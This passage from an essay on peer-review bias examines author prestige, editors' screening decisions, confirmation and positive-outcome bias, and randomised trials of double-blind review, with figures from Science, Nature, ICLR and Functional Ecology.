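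Reputation may also partly reflect favourable treatment in the past. An author whose name attracts readers gets more comments, more chances to revise and probably more citations, which make the next paper look like a safer choice. Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, prove under weak assumptions that even impartial editorial procedures put less prominent research programmes at a disadvantage. This disadvantage then widens the difference in reputation and makes those programmes less attractive to work in.

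Whether a scientist deserved past attention may not matter to a reviewer judging only the paper at hand. If the attention improved the scientist's work, the next paper is likely to be better either way. But when reviewers reason this way over many decisions, they can keep equally able people from ever building a record. Peer review could then miss a great deal of good science even if reviewers' individual predictions were accurate.

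A known name might also lead reviewers to read less carefully, since they already have some idea of the paper's quality. Their carelessness could easily add more error than the name removes. If seeing names made reviewers careless enough to raise σε² from 1 to 3, their average squared error would be 0.75, compared with 0.56 for careful reviewers who couldn't see the names. Nobody has good evidence of how often this happens. The errors that Okike and colleagues planted might have shown whether names make reviewers less careful, but reviewers found too few of them with or without the names.

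Reviewers have limited time, so there is a reasonable case for reading papers by authors with reliable records less closely and spending the time saved on papers by unknown authors. The extra scrutiny would make those papers easier to judge, so their authors' reputations would matter less. This would work only if editors made sure reviewers spent the saved time on them.

### Fairness to individual authors

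An estimate can be accurate on average and still be unfair to a particular author. The philosopher Remco Heesen made this argument about editors, who often know some authors' work but not others'. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* sets out a simple version of his model, in which an honest editor wants only to publish the best papers. Authors' average quality varies around zero with variance 1, each paper's quality varies around its author's average with variance 1, and the referees' combined score has an error variance of 1. The editor accepts papers with an expected quality above 2.

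The editor's best estimate of a paper's quality is two-thirds of the referees' score if she doesn't know the author, and halfway between the score and the author's average if she does. She accepts 5.1 per cent of papers by authors she knows and 4.2 per cent of the rest, even though the two groups are equally good. Her estimates for authors she knows are more spread out because she has more information about them, so more of those estimates pass the threshold when a journal accepts only the top few per cent.

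Heesen accepts that this knowledge raises the average quality of what the journal publishes, but considers it unjust to authors whose papers would have been accepted if the editor had known them. He therefore recommends triple-anonymous review, which hides authors' names from the editor too. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* argues that this wastes information. It proposes sending unfamiliar authors' papers to two referees and familiar authors' papers to one, which brings the acceptance rate for both groups to 4.2 per cent and makes their accepted papers equally good on average.

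However, equal rates for the two groups don't mean equal chances for equally good authors. On the same assumptions, the chances of acceptance work out as follows, in per cent:

| Author's average quality | Unknown to editor, two referees | Known to editor, two referees | Known to editor, one referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| All authors | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

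An excellent author the editor doesn't know is still about half as likely to be accepted as an equally excellent author she knows. The proposal balances the totals by making acceptance harder for familiar authors of lower quality, which doesn't help the excellent unknown author. To remove that author's disadvantage, the editor would need enough extra reviews to learn as much about the unknown author's paper as she knows about the familiar author's.

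Hiding names from the editor gives equally good authors equal chances, but in this model it does so by reducing the familiar author's chance to 24 per cent. The stranger gains only if the journal lowers its threshold to fill the space this leaves. Real editors may also recognise anonymised papers, particularly if they have heard the authors present them. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* points out that this happens more often to well-connected authors, so official anonymity could hide their advantage without removing it.

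## The view that unequal outcomes arise mostly outside reviewers' reports

Even if reviewers paid no attention to names, authors at famous universities could still publish more in leading journals. They might submit there more often, have the money for larger studies, or be rejected less often by editors. People who hold this view can accept that reviewers may be biased, but they claim that most of the gap comes from what happens before reviewers write their reports and from what editors do afterwards. If so, hiding authors' names from reviewers would leave most of the gap in place.

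### Who submits and who tries again

Unequal outcomes can arise before review if some groups submit less often than others. Ni, Basson and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals*, surveyed 4,805 researchers and found that 48.7 per cent of the men said they had submitted to *Science*, *Nature* or *PNAS*, compared with 37.0 per cent of the women. The difference remained after controlling for academic rank. Men and women who had submitted reported similar rates of acceptance and desk rejection. If there were equal numbers of male and female researchers, everyone who submitted sent one paper, and the journals accepted the same share from each sex, men would still publish about 32 per cent more papers in these journals than women.

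Women were more likely than men to say they had decided against submitting a paper because their work wasn't novel enough or because someone had advised them not to. But overall, they rated the quality of their research about as highly as men did.

These are self-reports. Equal acceptance rates also don't prove equal treatment. Ni and colleagues cite interviews in which women said they submitted only when confident of success. If that is common, women's submissions should be stronger on average and journals should accept them at a higher rate, so equal rates could hide a bias.

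Authors' choices also depend on how well journals review papers. *Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) presents a model in which growing numbers of submissions to top journals exhaust the supply of suitable reviewers. The quality of reviews then falls, which encourages still more authors to take a chance on submitting there.

Authors also differ in what they do after a rejection. In *Geographical Disparities in Navigating Rejection in Scientific Publications*, Chen, Rider and colleagues tracked 126,000 submissions that physics journals had rejected. Among papers that reviewers and editors had judged similarly, those by authors in North America, Europe and Oceania were 6.7 per cent more likely to appear elsewhere. Chen and colleagues think researchers in these regions know better how to interpret a rejection and resubmit. But they infer this knowledge from earlier publications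 and Western affiliations or co-authors, which might also impress editors and reviewers at the next journal.

### From submission to acceptance at *Science*

The most detailed evidence on editors comes from *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used the publisher's records to analyse 110,303 submissions to *Science* and its open-access sister journal, *Science Advances*. One of them, Aaron Clauset, is a deputy editor at *Science Advances*.

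Their article dates the submissions to 2015–2020. An earlier abstract by LaBerge and colleagues gives 2015–2019 for the same manuscripts, and CU Boulder's press release *Want to get published in a top-tier journal?* gives 2016–2020. All three describe a five-year period, so the article's dates fit only if the period began and ended partway through a year.

*Science* received 68,047 of the manuscripts. According to *Five years of submissions to Science and Science Advances*, a guide from Zhang's Science and Humanity Lab, editors passed 47,292 of them to the Board of Reviewing Editors, several hundred outside experts who quickly assess a manuscript, score it from 1 to 10 and suggest reviewers. The editors then sent 11,845 manuscripts (17 per cent of submissions) to full peer review and accepted 4,181 (35 per cent of those reviewed).

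Acceptance rates at *Science* varied widely. In this table, prestige, country and gender refer to the corresponding author, who deals with the journal on behalf of the team:

| Groups compared | Acceptance rates (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Most prestigious fifth, by institution, and least prestigious two-fifths | 11.6 and 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Ten or more authors, and five or fewer | 9.9 and 3.3 | 3.0 |
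| US or Canada, and China | 8.3 and 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Men and women | 6.4 and 5.3 | 1.2 |

Topic mattered even more. *Science* accepted 9.6 per cent of papers in a group of topics that included viruses and immunity, but 1.7 per cent in a group that included politics, economics and gender.

These data are observational. Nobody randomly hid the authors' names, and Zhang and colleagues had no independent measure of the papers' quality. Clauset told the University of Vermont that none of the findings "rise to the level of causality". Famous institutions and large teams may write better papers because they have more money and equipment. Editors may also favour projects that need large teams, such as the Human Genome Project, or worry about rejecting so many experts' work.

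Zhang and colleagues controlled for the characteristics in the table and for topic, since these tend to go together. At screening, the most prestigious institutions still had nearly twice the advantage of middle-ranking ones. Among papers that reached peer review, the top institutions' advantage was about a third as large as at screening.

### Gender, country and surnames

With the same controls, a female corresponding author's odds of reaching peer review at *Science* were about 8 per cent lower than a man's, and her odds of acceptance after review were about 12 per cent lower. Zhang and colleagues estimate that removing both differences would have added about 18 papers a year by female corresponding authors, an increase of 12 per cent. CU Boulder's release gives 23.

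Reviewers of both sexes at *Science* wrote slightly more positive reports when the corresponding author was a man. *Science Advances* showed no significant pattern like this, and the first author's gender had no consistent association with success at either journal. The analysis did not measure seniority, which could explain these results because men are more often senior. *Peer review and gender bias*, a study of 145 journals by Squazzoni, Bravo and colleagues (2021), found no comparable penalty for women.

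China was the only region whose authors were at a disadvantage at screening after the controls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese incentives for publishing in famous journals may have led researchers to submit papers that didn't suit *Science*. The Economist's *Too much Chinese science is ignored by the West* reports that Chinese universities often set publication quotas or paid bonuses until the government banned both practices in 2020. Most of the submissions came before the ban. But if screening had removed the unsuitable papers, the gap should have narrowed among the rest, and it did not narrow by a statistically significant amount.

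Zhang and colleagues also compared corresponding authors by surname. Those with Chinese surnames did worse if they worked in China than in the United States, and within the United States they did worse than those with other surnames. Both differences appeared at nearly every stage at both journals.

Bonuses in China can't easily explain the difference within the United States. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) described it as bias. That may be right, but the two groups may have differed in seniority or in the papers they submitted. Identity audits that vary the author's country can test for bias more directly.

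### Editors and their advisers

Zhang and colleagues used a mediation analysis to separate the editors' contribution from that of outside experts. The analysis estimates how much an author characteristic changes the expert's assessment, and how much that assessment then changes the editor's decision. Combining the two estimates gives the part of the gap that passes through the expert. The method attributes the rest to the editor.

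At screening, the board's scores accounted for 38 per cent of the association with prestige, 36 to 40 per cent for team size, 42 to 46 per cent for region and 61 per cent for gender, where the association was small. At peer review, editors accounted for at least 67 per cent of every association. In their abstract, LaBerge and colleagues attributed the associations "primarily" to editors. That fits the peer-review stage well, but at screening editors and the board had similar shares.

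An obvious objection is that editors usually follow the advice they get. Editors sent peer reviewers 82 per cent of the papers that the board scored 8 to 10, and 5 per cent of those it scored 1 to 5. After peer review, editors accepted 72 per cent of papers whose reports were one standard deviation more positive than average, and 10 per cent of those whose reports were one standard deviation more negative.

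Yet reviewers' advice can largely decide which papers succeed without causing much of the gap between groups. Suppose a favourable report raises a paper's chance of acceptance from 10 to 70 per cent, and that 52 per cent of papers from famous universities receive one, compared with 48 per cent of other papers. The reports then create a gap of only 2.4 percentage points. If the actual gap is 10 points, most of it must have other causes.

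The mediation analysis may still attribute too much of the gap at peer review to editors. An algorithm measured the reviewers' advice by how positive their reports sounded, but a politely worded report can describe a fatal flaw. If only half the variation in these tone scores reflected what reviewers advised, the reviewers' estimated share of the gap would be roughly half their true share. The editors' share also includes any response to quality that the scores missed, so a large share doesn't show that editors were biased. However, editors choose the reviewers, so they have some influence over the advice they receive.

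### How screening can hide bias

The prestige gap may be smaller at peer review because reviewers, who know the subject better and read more closely, pay less attention to where authors work. But editors' screening can also shrink the gap, even if reviewers are no fairer than editors, because it changes which papers reviewers see.

In an invented example, two groups of authors each submit 20 excellent papers, 30 good ones and 50 weak ones. Editors send reviewers all of group A's excellent and good papers, but only the 20 excellent papers and 10 of the good ones from group B. The reviewers treat the groups alike, accepting every excellent paper and a fifth of the good ones:

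| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Sent to reviewers | 50 | 30 |
| Accepted | 26 | 22 |
| Accepted, as a share of reviewed papers | 52% | 73% |

Someone who saw only the reviewed papers would think that group B had an advantage, although the editors had blocked 20 of its good papers. Bias among reviewers could also go unnoticed. If reviewers rejected all ten of the good group B papers that reached them, they would still accept 67 per cent of the group's reviewed papers, above group A's 52 per cent.

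In the example, the group that editors favoured did worse at review, but at *Science* and the *Nature* journals, top institutions did better at both stages. *Uptake and outcome of manuscripts in Nature journals by review model* (McGillivray and De Ranieri, 2018) covers 128,454 submissions to 25 *Nature* journals between 2015 and 2017. Editors sent out 37 per cent of papers from the world's ten top-ranked universities, 25 per cent from those ranked 11 to 100 and 17 per cent from lower-ranked ones. Of those reviewed, they accepted 49, 43 and 40 per cent respectively. Papers from the top ten were therefore about 2.1 times as likely as those from the lowest-ranked group to be sent to review, and about 1.2 times as likely to be accepted once reviewed.

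If editors had applied a lower standard to famous universities at screening, those universities' reviewed papers should have tended to do worse, unless their submissions were stronger or their names helped again later. So the figures don't fit bias at screening alone. They could reflect better papers, favouritism at both stages or some of each, and McGillivray and De Ranieri had no measure of quality to distinguish these explanations.

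When authors submitting to the *Nature* journals chose double-blind review, editors accepted 37 per cent of the reviewed papers from the top ten universities and 23 per cent from the lowest-ranked group, so a gap may persist even when reviewers don't see names. But only 30 of these reviewed papers came from the top ten, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

An experiment could settle whether authors' names affect screening. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if *Science* anonymised about a third of one year's submissions, it could detect an effect on the board's scores only half as large as their regressions suggest.

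### Close decisions at equal scores

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference with double-blind review, publishes scores and decisions even for rejected papers. An organiser called an area chair makes the final decision on each paper. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied 10,416 submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose average scores were close to the point at which half of papers are accepted. They could compare institutions only from 2021 onwards.

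Ibrahim and colleagues found that, among papers with equal reviewer scores, area chairs accepted those without an author from a top-25 computer science institution less often than those with one. The gap was 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on which part of the data they used. When the researchers did not adjust for scores, it was 1.7 to 3.2 points. Reviewers' scores may therefore have contributed to the gap too, but that contribution was not statistically significant.

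Double-blind review at ICLR does not always hide authors' identities, because authors may post a preprint, a public version of the paper, before the decision. The gap at equal scores was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified this way and 0.2 points among the others. This suggests that area chairs were responding to names, but authors choose whether to post preprints, so the two groups of papers may also have differed in other ways.

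Ibrahim and colleagues then used an outcome test on rejected as well as accepted papers, since a higher bar for less prestigious authors would also have kept out papers that later did well. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no evidence of a higher bar in citations, novelty or the other outcomes they measured. But the test could miss area chairs who used prestige as accurate evidence of quality, which double-blind review is also supposed to prevent.

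### Resources and earlier bias

If famous universities publish more because they have better equipment and larger teams, their advantage may still be what Traag and Waltman call a disparity, a difference that results from an earlier bias. Suppose a funder unfairly turns down researchers from lesser-known universities, who then have to run smaller studies. An editor who prefers larger studies for sound scientific reasons will reject more of their papers. The funder's decision therefore leaves them with fewer publications, which may hurt their next grant application. Zhang and colleagues' data can't show how often this happens, because the data begin when a manuscript reaches the journal.

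## The view that reviewers favour what they already believe

On this view, reviewers judge a study's methods more harshly when its results contradict what they already believe. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. It could count against any paper, including one by a famous author. Double-blind review can hide the author's name, but reviewers still see the results.

Confirmation bias is easy to confuse with two other preferences. Reviewers may prefer positive results, which show an effect or difference, to null results, which show none, regardless of which theory the results support. They may also prefer papers that use the reviewers' own methods or cite their work. A reviewer could have any of these preferences without the others, so a good experiment has to vary one and keep the rest fixed.

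### One study with different results

Psychologists disagreed about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists, who used rewards to change behaviour, almost all denied that it does. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 guest reviewers from a behaviourist journal to referee a short paper on this question for a forthcoming book. He did not tell them that the paper was invented or who had supposedly written it.

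The introduction and methods were the same in every version. In one, children who had earned toys for solving puzzles were later more interested in puzzles than children who had just been given them to play with. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the two curves, so that the rewarded children were less interested. A third version left out the results. The last two had ambiguous results, and the discussion supported the behaviourist view in one and opposed it in the other.

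Sixty-seven referees replied. They rated the paper on scales that Mahoney converted to run from 0 to 6:

| Results in the paper | Referees | Methods | Recommendation | Noticed an accidental error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported behaviourism | 12 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Contradicted behaviourism | 14 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| Left out | 14 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, supportive discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
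| Ambiguous, opposing discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

Referees rated the same methods 1.8 points higher when the result supported behaviourism than when it contradicted it. A preference for positive results can't explain this, because both versions showed a clear difference of the same size. But the referees gave their worst recommendations to the versions with ambiguous results, even when the discussion favoured their view.

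Mahoney had accidentally written in the paper that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 referees who saw the unwelcome result pointed out this error, compared with three of the 12 who saw the welcome one.

These numbers are so small that if one more referee of the welcome version had mentioned the error, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The gap in the methods ratings is also imprecise, and could be anything from very small to more than three points. Referees who read the same version hardly agreed about its methods, with a correlation of 0.03, although they had expected about 0.69. Mahoney also inferred the referees' opinions from the journal they reviewed for instead of asking them.

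In Mahoney's experiment, reviewers' recommendations were about 0.8 standard deviations better for welcome results than for unwelcome ones. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, which had many more reviewers, showing Vernon Smith's name instead of no name improved recommendations by about as much. Mahoney's results therefore don't show that content distorts reviews more than fame does.

### How people come to find more faults

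An experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) suggests how reviewers might come to favour what they already believe. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, describes how they recruited 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it didn't. One study compared murder rates in different states, and the other compared rates within states before and after they adopted the death penalty. The researchers varied which design went with which result.

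Students preferred whichever study agreed with them, regardless of its design. Supporters of the death penalty praised the choice of states when a comparison between states favoured their side, and criticised that choice when the comparison didn't. So a reviewer who seems to prefer certain methods may actually prefer the results those methods produced.

Edwards and Smith (1996) tested the idea that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and look for faults in those they disagree with. MacCoun reports that they did find extra scrutiny of disagreeable arguments, especially among people with strong feelings about the issue. This fits Mahoney's study, in which most referees who received the unwelcome version of the paper caught his accidental error.

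These experiments did not involve real peer review. MacCoun notes that the bias is robust in people with extreme views but hard to reproduce in people with moderate ones. It may therefore be a serious problem in a field split into hostile camps and a minor one where most reviewers have no strong opinion. In a later study, Lord and colleagues removed the bias by asking people how they would have judged the research if it had found the opposite, but not by telling them to be unbiased.

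Mahoney suggested asking referees to judge a study's topic and methods before they see its results. This might protect papers with unwelcome findings, because his referees liked the version without results about as much as the one that supported their views. It would not make referees agree with each other, though, and several of Mahoney's referees complained about having to judge an incomplete paper.

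### Politics and unconventional medicine

Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) applied a similar design to political opinions. They sent reviewers a brief report comparing the psychological wellbeing of student political activists with that of other students. In half the copies, they swapped the two groups throughout the results and discussion, which reversed the finding. They had chosen some reviewers who were more liberal and some who were less so, and told them all that the study was about a new evaluation form.

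The reviewers' politics sometimes affected whether they thought the paper publishable, but mostly did not affect their ratings on specific scientific criteria. This counts against the claim that reviewers express their dislike by finding fault with methods. They may instead have decided that a paper they disliked was less worth publishing. If so, a form that asks for separate ratings could reveal the bias, because an editor would see good marks next to a poor recommendation.

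Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) sent the same fictitious paper about TENS to 33 people chosen for their known opinions on the treatment, which passes a weak electric current through the skin to relieve pain. Eight supporters and eight opponents replied, and the supporters reviewed the paper more favourably.

The size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only 16 replies. The experiment also can't show which side was biased, since the supporters may have been too generous, the opponents too strict, or both. Ernst and colleagues recommended that editors who know about this problem invite referees with differing views, which editors can do without knowing who is right.

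A later randomised trial by Ernst, Resch and another doctor varied the treatment instead. Geoff Watts reported in *Times Higher Education* that the reviewers did not know they were being assessed. Each received a paper on treating obesity with either hydroxycitrate, which represented conventional medicine, or homeopathic sulphur. The median mark was 67 per cent for the conventional version and 57 per cent for the homeopathic one. Marks varied widely for both, and the researchers thought the effect was probably too small to keep technically good papers out of conventional journals.

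A critic in The Scientist's *Biased Reviewers?* objected that labelling a treatment unconventional was bound to invite closer examination. The critic also asked whether there was any scientific reason to expect the treatment to work. If there wasn't, reviewers had grounds to doubt a positive result, and their lower marks might not reflect prejudice.

### Positive and null results

In the best-known experiment on positive-outcome bias, Emerson, Warme and colleagues wrote two versions of a fabricated report of a randomised trial, one with a positive main finding and one finding no difference. According to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by EASE, an association of science editors, 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals returned reports.

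Of the reviewers who saw the positive version, 97.3 per cent recommended publication, compared with 80.0 per cent of those who saw the null version. The positive version also received a higher average score for its methods, 8.24 against 7.53, although the methods sections were identical. Emerson and colleagues had planted errors in both versions, and reviewers caught an average of 0.41 in the positive version and 0.85 in the null one.

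A null result can come from a study too small or too crude to detect a real effect, so reviewers have some reason to check one carefully. But mistakes can produce positive results too, and reviewers of the positive version reported fewer of them. They may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not bothered to report them, since a reviewer who recommends publication has less need to list every fault. The same could be true of Mahoney's accidental error. Either way, the editor would not hear about the errors.

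The 17-point gap in recommendations is close to the 19-point gap that Okike and colleagues found for famous names at one of the same journals. But null results are much more common than papers by past presidents of a professional academy, so a bias against null results could affect many more authors.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a preregistered field experiment in which researchers submitted dummy papers to a 2015 psychology conference. Reviewers only slightly preferred statistically significant results. They may have known more than most reviewers about the harm of suppressing null results, so the effect could be larger elsewhere.

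*Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions of medical trials. After adjustment for study characteristics and quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for papers with positive results. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to almost double the odds. The study also couldn't include null results that authors never submitted, perhaps because they expected a rejection.

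None of this establishes confirmation bias, because a reviewer with no opinion about a treatment may still think it is more useful for readers to learn that it works than that it doesn't.

### Citations to the reviewer's own work

A paper can also please a reviewer by citing their work. *Cite-seeing and reviewing* tested this with 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at two double-blind conferences, ICML 2020 in machine learning and EC 2021 in economics and computation.

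Simply comparing scores from cited and uncited reviewers would be misleading, because cited reviewers may know the subject better, be more senior or have asked to review the paper. Reviewers are also quick to notice when a paper wrongly leaves out their own work, and may have good reason to mark it down. In their study, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues tried to allow for these differences and for the quality of the papers. At EC, they also arranged for more papers to have a cited reviewer, as long as the reviewers still suited the papers.

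Citing a reviewer raised that reviewer's score by an estimated 0.23 points on a five-point scale at EC, and by up to 0.42 on a six-point scale at ICML. An extra point from one reviewer improves a paper's position by 11 per cent on average, so the EC effect would improve it by about 2.5 per cent. That is small, but adding a citation takes an author almost no effort. But the researchers did not assign citations at random, so some of the effect may come from differences they did not account for.

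Barnett, in *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?*, found no evidence that reviewers favoured manuscripts citing their work in the first round of review. He analysed more than 37,000 reviews at four journals that publish their reviews, comparing reviewers of the same manuscript. The odds of a favourable recommendation were 0.84 times as high for reviewers cited in the first version as for those not cited (interval 0.69 to 1.03). For reviewers cited in later versions, the odds were 1.61 times as high (interval 1.16 to 2.23).

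Some reviewers may have demanded a citation and then approved the paper once they got it. Others may have asked for a relevant reference and been satisfied with the correction, so the later effect isn't necessarily improper. The conflicting results for first versions could reflect differences between fields, or the journals' reviewers may have been more careful because anyone could read their reports.

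Citation bias could reflect vanity or self-interest. It has little to do with what reviewers believe, since a paper may cite a reviewer in order to disagree with them.

### Whether doubting a surprising result is bias

The main defence against the charge of confirmation bias is that reviewers should need more evidence for telepathy than for a routine finding. Researchers have tested this defence by asking people to judge studies of claims that most scientists reject.

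In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) first tested advanced science students. According to MacCoun, he led them to hold weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed them research of low or high quality. They rated studies more highly when the results agreed with those beliefs, particularly when the beliefs were strong.

Koehler then surveyed scientists on both sides of the debate about extrasensory perception. A blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), reports that he sent materials to 195 parapsychologists, 38 per cent of whom replied, and 131 sceptics, 30 per cent of whom replied. Respondents read about a hypothetical telepathy experiment with good or bad methods and positive or negative results. Both groups favoured studies that agreed with them. The sceptics did so somewhat more strongly,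 but the difference was only marginally significant.

In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (2010), Hergovich and colleagues showed 711 psychologists an abstract about predicting 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol, from either astrological factors or the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The researchers also varied the quality of the methods and whether the predictions succeeded. Psychologists tended to rate a study's quality higher when the result matched their expectations, for example when astrology failed to predict behaviour. Neither a general dislike of astrology nor a general preference for positive results can explain this, because the effect depended on the combination of topic and result.

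In *Bias in the evaluation of psychology studies*, 100 people with a background in psychology read virtually identical abstracts, labelled as either neuroscience or parapsychology. They rated the neuroscience version as more valid and reliable. Participants more sympathetic to parapsychological ideas rated the parapsychology version higher than less sympathetic participants did.

Whether these reactions are mistakes depends on how a prior belief should affect a reader's judgement. Bayes' rule gives the answer for the conclusion:

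odds after the result = odds before × P(result if claim is true) / P(result if claim is false)

The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose a telepathy experiment has an 80 per cent chance of a positive result if telepathy exists, and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 16. Two people can read the study correctly and still disagree about telepathy. After a positive result, a sceptic who thought the chance of telepathy was 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 1.6 per cent, and someone who thought it was 50 per cent should raise it to 94 per cent.

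MacCoun argues that such differences in prior belief don't justify different ratings of the evidence. Readers may also set different standards of proof. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, a reviewer should accept the claim only when it is at least 80 per cent likely. But the reviewer can reject the conclusion and still give the methods a good mark. A reviewer who marks down the methods because the claim is unlikely, and then doubts the conclusion for the same reason, counts the same doubt twice.

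The case for a lower mark is that readers can't see everything that happened in a study, and a very surprising result is a sign that something may have gone wrong. Suppose both readers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that the experiment has a hidden flaw, which would produce a positive result half the time whether or not telepathy exists. If both read the same methods section and reason correctly, then after a positive result the sceptic will put the chance of a flaw at 52 per cent and the other reader will put it at only 12 per cent.

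The two reviewers should still agree about the strength of the evidence. Once they allow for hidden flaws, a positive result is 77 per cent likely if telepathy exists and 9.5 per cent likely if it doesn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8. The sceptic can therefore reasonably suspect that the experiment went wrong, but can't claim on those grounds that the design described in the paper is worse. On a review form, the result shouldn't affect a reviewer's rating of whether the design was suitable, but it can affect how confident the reviewer is that the study was sound.

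This defence works much better for astrology than for ordinary scientific disputes. A reader who gave a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true before reading the study should raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw only from 10 to 22 per cent. Mahoney's referees would have needed very strong evidence against the unwelcome result to justify a large drop in their confidence, but psychologists were still arguing about the question.

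Even when it is reasonable to scrutinise surprising results more closely, doing so lets through errors in papers that reviewers agree with. Those papers make the accepted view look better supported, which gives later reviewers more reason to doubt papers that challenge it. The literature can become biased this way even if each reviewer reasons correctly from published work.

Williams, in *Are Different Standards Warranted to Evaluate Psi?*, warns that holding research on psychic phenomena to different standards may damage the integrity of science, and discusses using Bayes' rule to make people's assumptions explicit. The blog post *The Control Group Is Out Of Control* argues that parapsychologists get positive results about as easily as other scientists do, although most scientists think there is nothing for them to find. If those scientists are right, ordinary methods may produce false positives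 in any field. A reviewer who finds those methods too weak for telepathy should then also question them in studies whose results seem plausible.

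## Does hiding authors' names change the verdict?

The four views imply different results when a journal hides authors' names from its reviewers. If reviewers reward famous names, well-known authors' scores should fall relative to everyone else's. People who regard reputation as useful evidence expect the same change, but think it will make the verdicts less accurate. If unequal outcomes arise mostly outside reviewers' reports, most of the gap between groups should remain. If reviewers mainly favour what they already believe, hiding names should make little difference.

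*The present and future of peer review* ranks studies by how much they can show, with randomised trials above comparisons of one journal before and after a change, and those above comparisons of different journals. But even a trial may use unrepresentative submissions.

### Two journals that assigned submissions at random

The economist Rebecca Blank ran an experiment at the *American Economic Review* that covered 1,498 papers between 1987 and 1989. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin summarise her results in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well whether or not referees saw their names. Authors at middling institutions, foreign authors and authors outside universities did better when referees saw their names. Women did slightly better when the journal hid names, but the difference was small enough to be due to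 chance.

Tomkins and colleagues derive an odds ratio of only 1.02 for authors at the top 50 institutions, so being named gave them practically no advantage. These authors should have gained most if referees simply rewarded prestige. Perhaps referees recognised work from leading departments anyway, so hiding the names changed little. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would end double-blind review, partly because it was difficult to keep authors anonymous.

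A more recent trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* produced a much clearer result. All authors submitted manuscripts without their names, and the journal then added title pages with the authors' names to a randomly chosen half. The journal received 3,739 papers between 2019 and 2022 and sent 1,432 to reviewers.

In *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, Fox and colleagues (2023) found that hiding names lowered the average rating and made editors less likely to invite a revision or resubmission. When reviewers saw names, papers did much better if the first author lived in a country with a high human development index (a measure of income, education and life expectancy) or high English proficiency. When reviewers didn't see names, the first author's country made little difference. Hiding names didn't change the difference between men's and women's results.

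Fox (2023) reports in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* that authors in poorer countries received similar reviews whether their names were shown or hidden. Showing names therefore helped authors in richer countries without lowering the scores of those in poorer ones, although, as with Smith and Inoua, the latter can still lose out when space is limited.

The *Functional Ecology* result also weakens the case for using an author's country as evidence of a paper's quality. A reviewer should favour papers from richer countries only if those papers are better on average. Reviewers who couldn't see names rated papers from richer and poorer countries about equally, so the two groups apparently didn't differ in quality among papers that reached review. Researchers in richer countries might still do more careful work in ways a reader can't see, but only if that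 extra care made almost no difference to how good the manuscript looked.

### Doubts about the ecology trial

Hilda Bastian, who studies peer review and has held editorial roles at several journals, examined the trial's data in PLOS's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*. (Her list of ten randomised trials omits Blank's, which included slightly more papers than the *Functional Ecology* trial sent to reviewers.)

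Her most important objection is that Fox and colleagues counted a paper as successful if the journal either invited a revision or rejected it but allowed the authors to submit a new version. The journal eventually publishes nearly all the papers in the first group, but this isn't true of the second. One result related to prestige was statistically significant for the combined outcome but not for invitations to revise alone. The researchers also didn't follow the papers through to publication, so they can't say how many more papers from poorer countries the journal would publish if it hid authors' names.

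Bastian also couldn't find an analysis plan written in advance, and the trial ran for three years although the journal had planned two. Researchers who decide when to stop or which outcomes to combine after seeing the data can easily produce a misleading result. There is no evidence that this happened here, but a published plan would have helped rule it out. All three researchers were editors at the journal that published the results.

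Editors saw the authors' names in both halves of the trial. They were more likely to send out papers for review from highly developed or English-speaking countries, so some of the gap arose before review. The similar ratings that reviewers gave without names apply only to papers that passed this screening.

Bastian still concludes that hiding names appeared to reduce prestige bias in the first round of review, though she is unsure by how much.

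### A conference where both kinds of reviewer read the same papers

WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly split 242 reviewers into two equal groups, one that saw the authors' names and one that didn't. It assigned each paper two reviewers from each group. At the end of the experiment, 500 papers remained, 47 of them with only three reviews.

Tomkins and colleagues used the blinded reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality. They then tested whether reviewers who could see authors' names were more likely to favour papers by certain authors, including famous ones, over others of similar estimated quality. They defined a famous author as one with at least three papers at earlier WSDM conferences and at least 100 publications in total.

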